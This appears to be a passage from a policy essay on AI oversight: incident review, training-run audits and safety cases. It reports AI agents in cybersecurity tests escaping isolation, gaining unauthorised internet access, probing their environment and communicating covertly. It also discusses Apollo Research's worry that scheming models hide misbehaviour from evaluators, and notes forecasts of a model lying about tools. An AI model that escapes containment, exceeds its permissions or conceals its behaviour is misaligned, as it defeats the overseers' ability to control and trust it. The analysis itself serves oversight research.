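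Better monitoring might still not have been enough, because OpenAI's staff had seen earlier warning signs. One team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided not to stop the test. After an outage in early July, the people who responded did not know how significant the communication between agents was, and OpenAI resumed the tests.

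An outside reviewer who saw every serious alert and how staff had resolved it could have connected these events. The reviewer might have made the same mistake, since the signs look clearer in hindsight. But the reviewer would not have been responsible for finishing the tests, and could have asked why they were continuing.

The tests also deserved review. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity test, and some of those 198 may have had no solution. They made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. A reviewer might have recommended removing the impossible tasks or giving agents a safe way to give up.

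An auditor who read a random sample of a few thousand of the billions of runs would almost certainly have missed the Medicare case. Checking that an alarm covered every run with internet access would have been better. OpenAI now has such alarms, and Kwon said they allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours.

Australia is considering a legal duty to report AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A deadline could have removed most of the four-week delay, but not the eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. A reporting duty also covers only incidents the company finds. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia. The strength of that evidence depends on how many known breaches the same search would detect.

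Outside testing can also cause harm. OpenAI has disclosed that its models went beyond their intended boundaries in cybersecurity tests run by other organisations, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Independent evaluators therefore need the same containment and monitoring that they ask of developers.

### Testing only the final model

Developers traditionally concentrate their safety tests on the model they are about to release. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and the incidents of 2026 confirm this. Even perfect final tests would come too late to prevent harm during training.

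Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (5 July 2026) argues that the final model may hide what earlier versions revealed. According to Apollo, a scheming model escapes detection if it chooses well when to misbehave and evaluators don't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Signs of scheming might appear partway through training and then disappear, either because the model learns to hide them or because the developer trains away the signs it can see.

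Apollo is especially worried about repeated repairs. A developer that finds suspicious reasoning may add examples of better reasoning to the training data. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many repairs the developer may have selected a model for passing its checks. Passing a final test would then be weak evidence that the model is safe.

Apollo proposes that outsiders examine intermediate versions of the model, the data and rewards used in training, and a log of what the developer changed when something went wrong. It suggests starting with old training runs or small slices of data to limit the risk to trade secrets. The outsiders can do this work during training, so it need not delay a release.

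The Hugging Face incident partly supports this proposal. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication and forbidden probing of the agents' surroundings had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model and had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. An outsider who compared intermediate versions could have seen the rise. But this misbehaviour was still visible in the tests, so the incident doesn't show that a final model can hide behaviour that was visible in an earlier version.

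Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Outside experiments, nobody has yet seen a model of the kind Apollo fears, so nobody knows how well the proposed methods would work. Apollo also plans to carry out these assessments itself and would gain if they became standard.

The final model still needs testing because it is the one people will use. A fault in an intermediate version may be gone by release, and the last stage of training may have introduced a new one. The product's instructions, tools and safeguards may also be put together only at the end of development. OpenAI based its forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would lie about tools on tests of the release candidate, and testing an earlier version might have produced a different forecast.

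UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that evaluators test throughout a model's life: when it surpasses earlier models during training, when the developer adds a tool after release, and when outside research makes new abilities available to users.

### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed writing safety cases for training runs, though people usually write them for finished systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still ties safety cases to deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already covered decisions about whether to develop a system.

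OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. At the "High" level, it requires adequate safeguards before deployment. A model may cross either threshold during a training run, so safeguards that depend on the threshold can arrive late. A safety case written before the run would have to cover what happens if the model becomes more capable than expected.

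The main claim might be that the model will not access any outside computer without permission at any point in the training run. This is harder to support than a claim about a released product. The model does not exist when the developer writes the argument, and it changes throughout the run. There is no usage data, and a single run provides no failure rate. The developer has to argue from earlier models, smaller runs, tests of the model's isolation and the chance that a monitor would catch a violation in time.

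OpenAI has started to collect some of this evidence. In August it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it ran smaller experiments to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. It began to require chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also kept a significant number of workloads involving Astra paused until they met stricter security requirements.

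Reviewers should be sceptical of an argument that relies mainly on isolation. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment before the Hugging Face incident, but the agents escaped through previously unknown weaknesses. A safety case for those tests could have cited the validation truthfully and still reached a false conclusion. The same objection applies to any claim that a more capable model will stay inside an environment that held a weaker one. The argument therefore also needs evidence that monitors would detect an escape and that staff would stop it.

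A safety case for training also needs a rule for when it lapses, because the developer can't wait until the run ends to find out that the case was wrong. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A safety case could go further and require the run to stop after any confirmed, unauthorised internet access until an outsider has reviewed the argument again. That rule would have stopped the work when OpenAI's staff observed such access in late May, about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.
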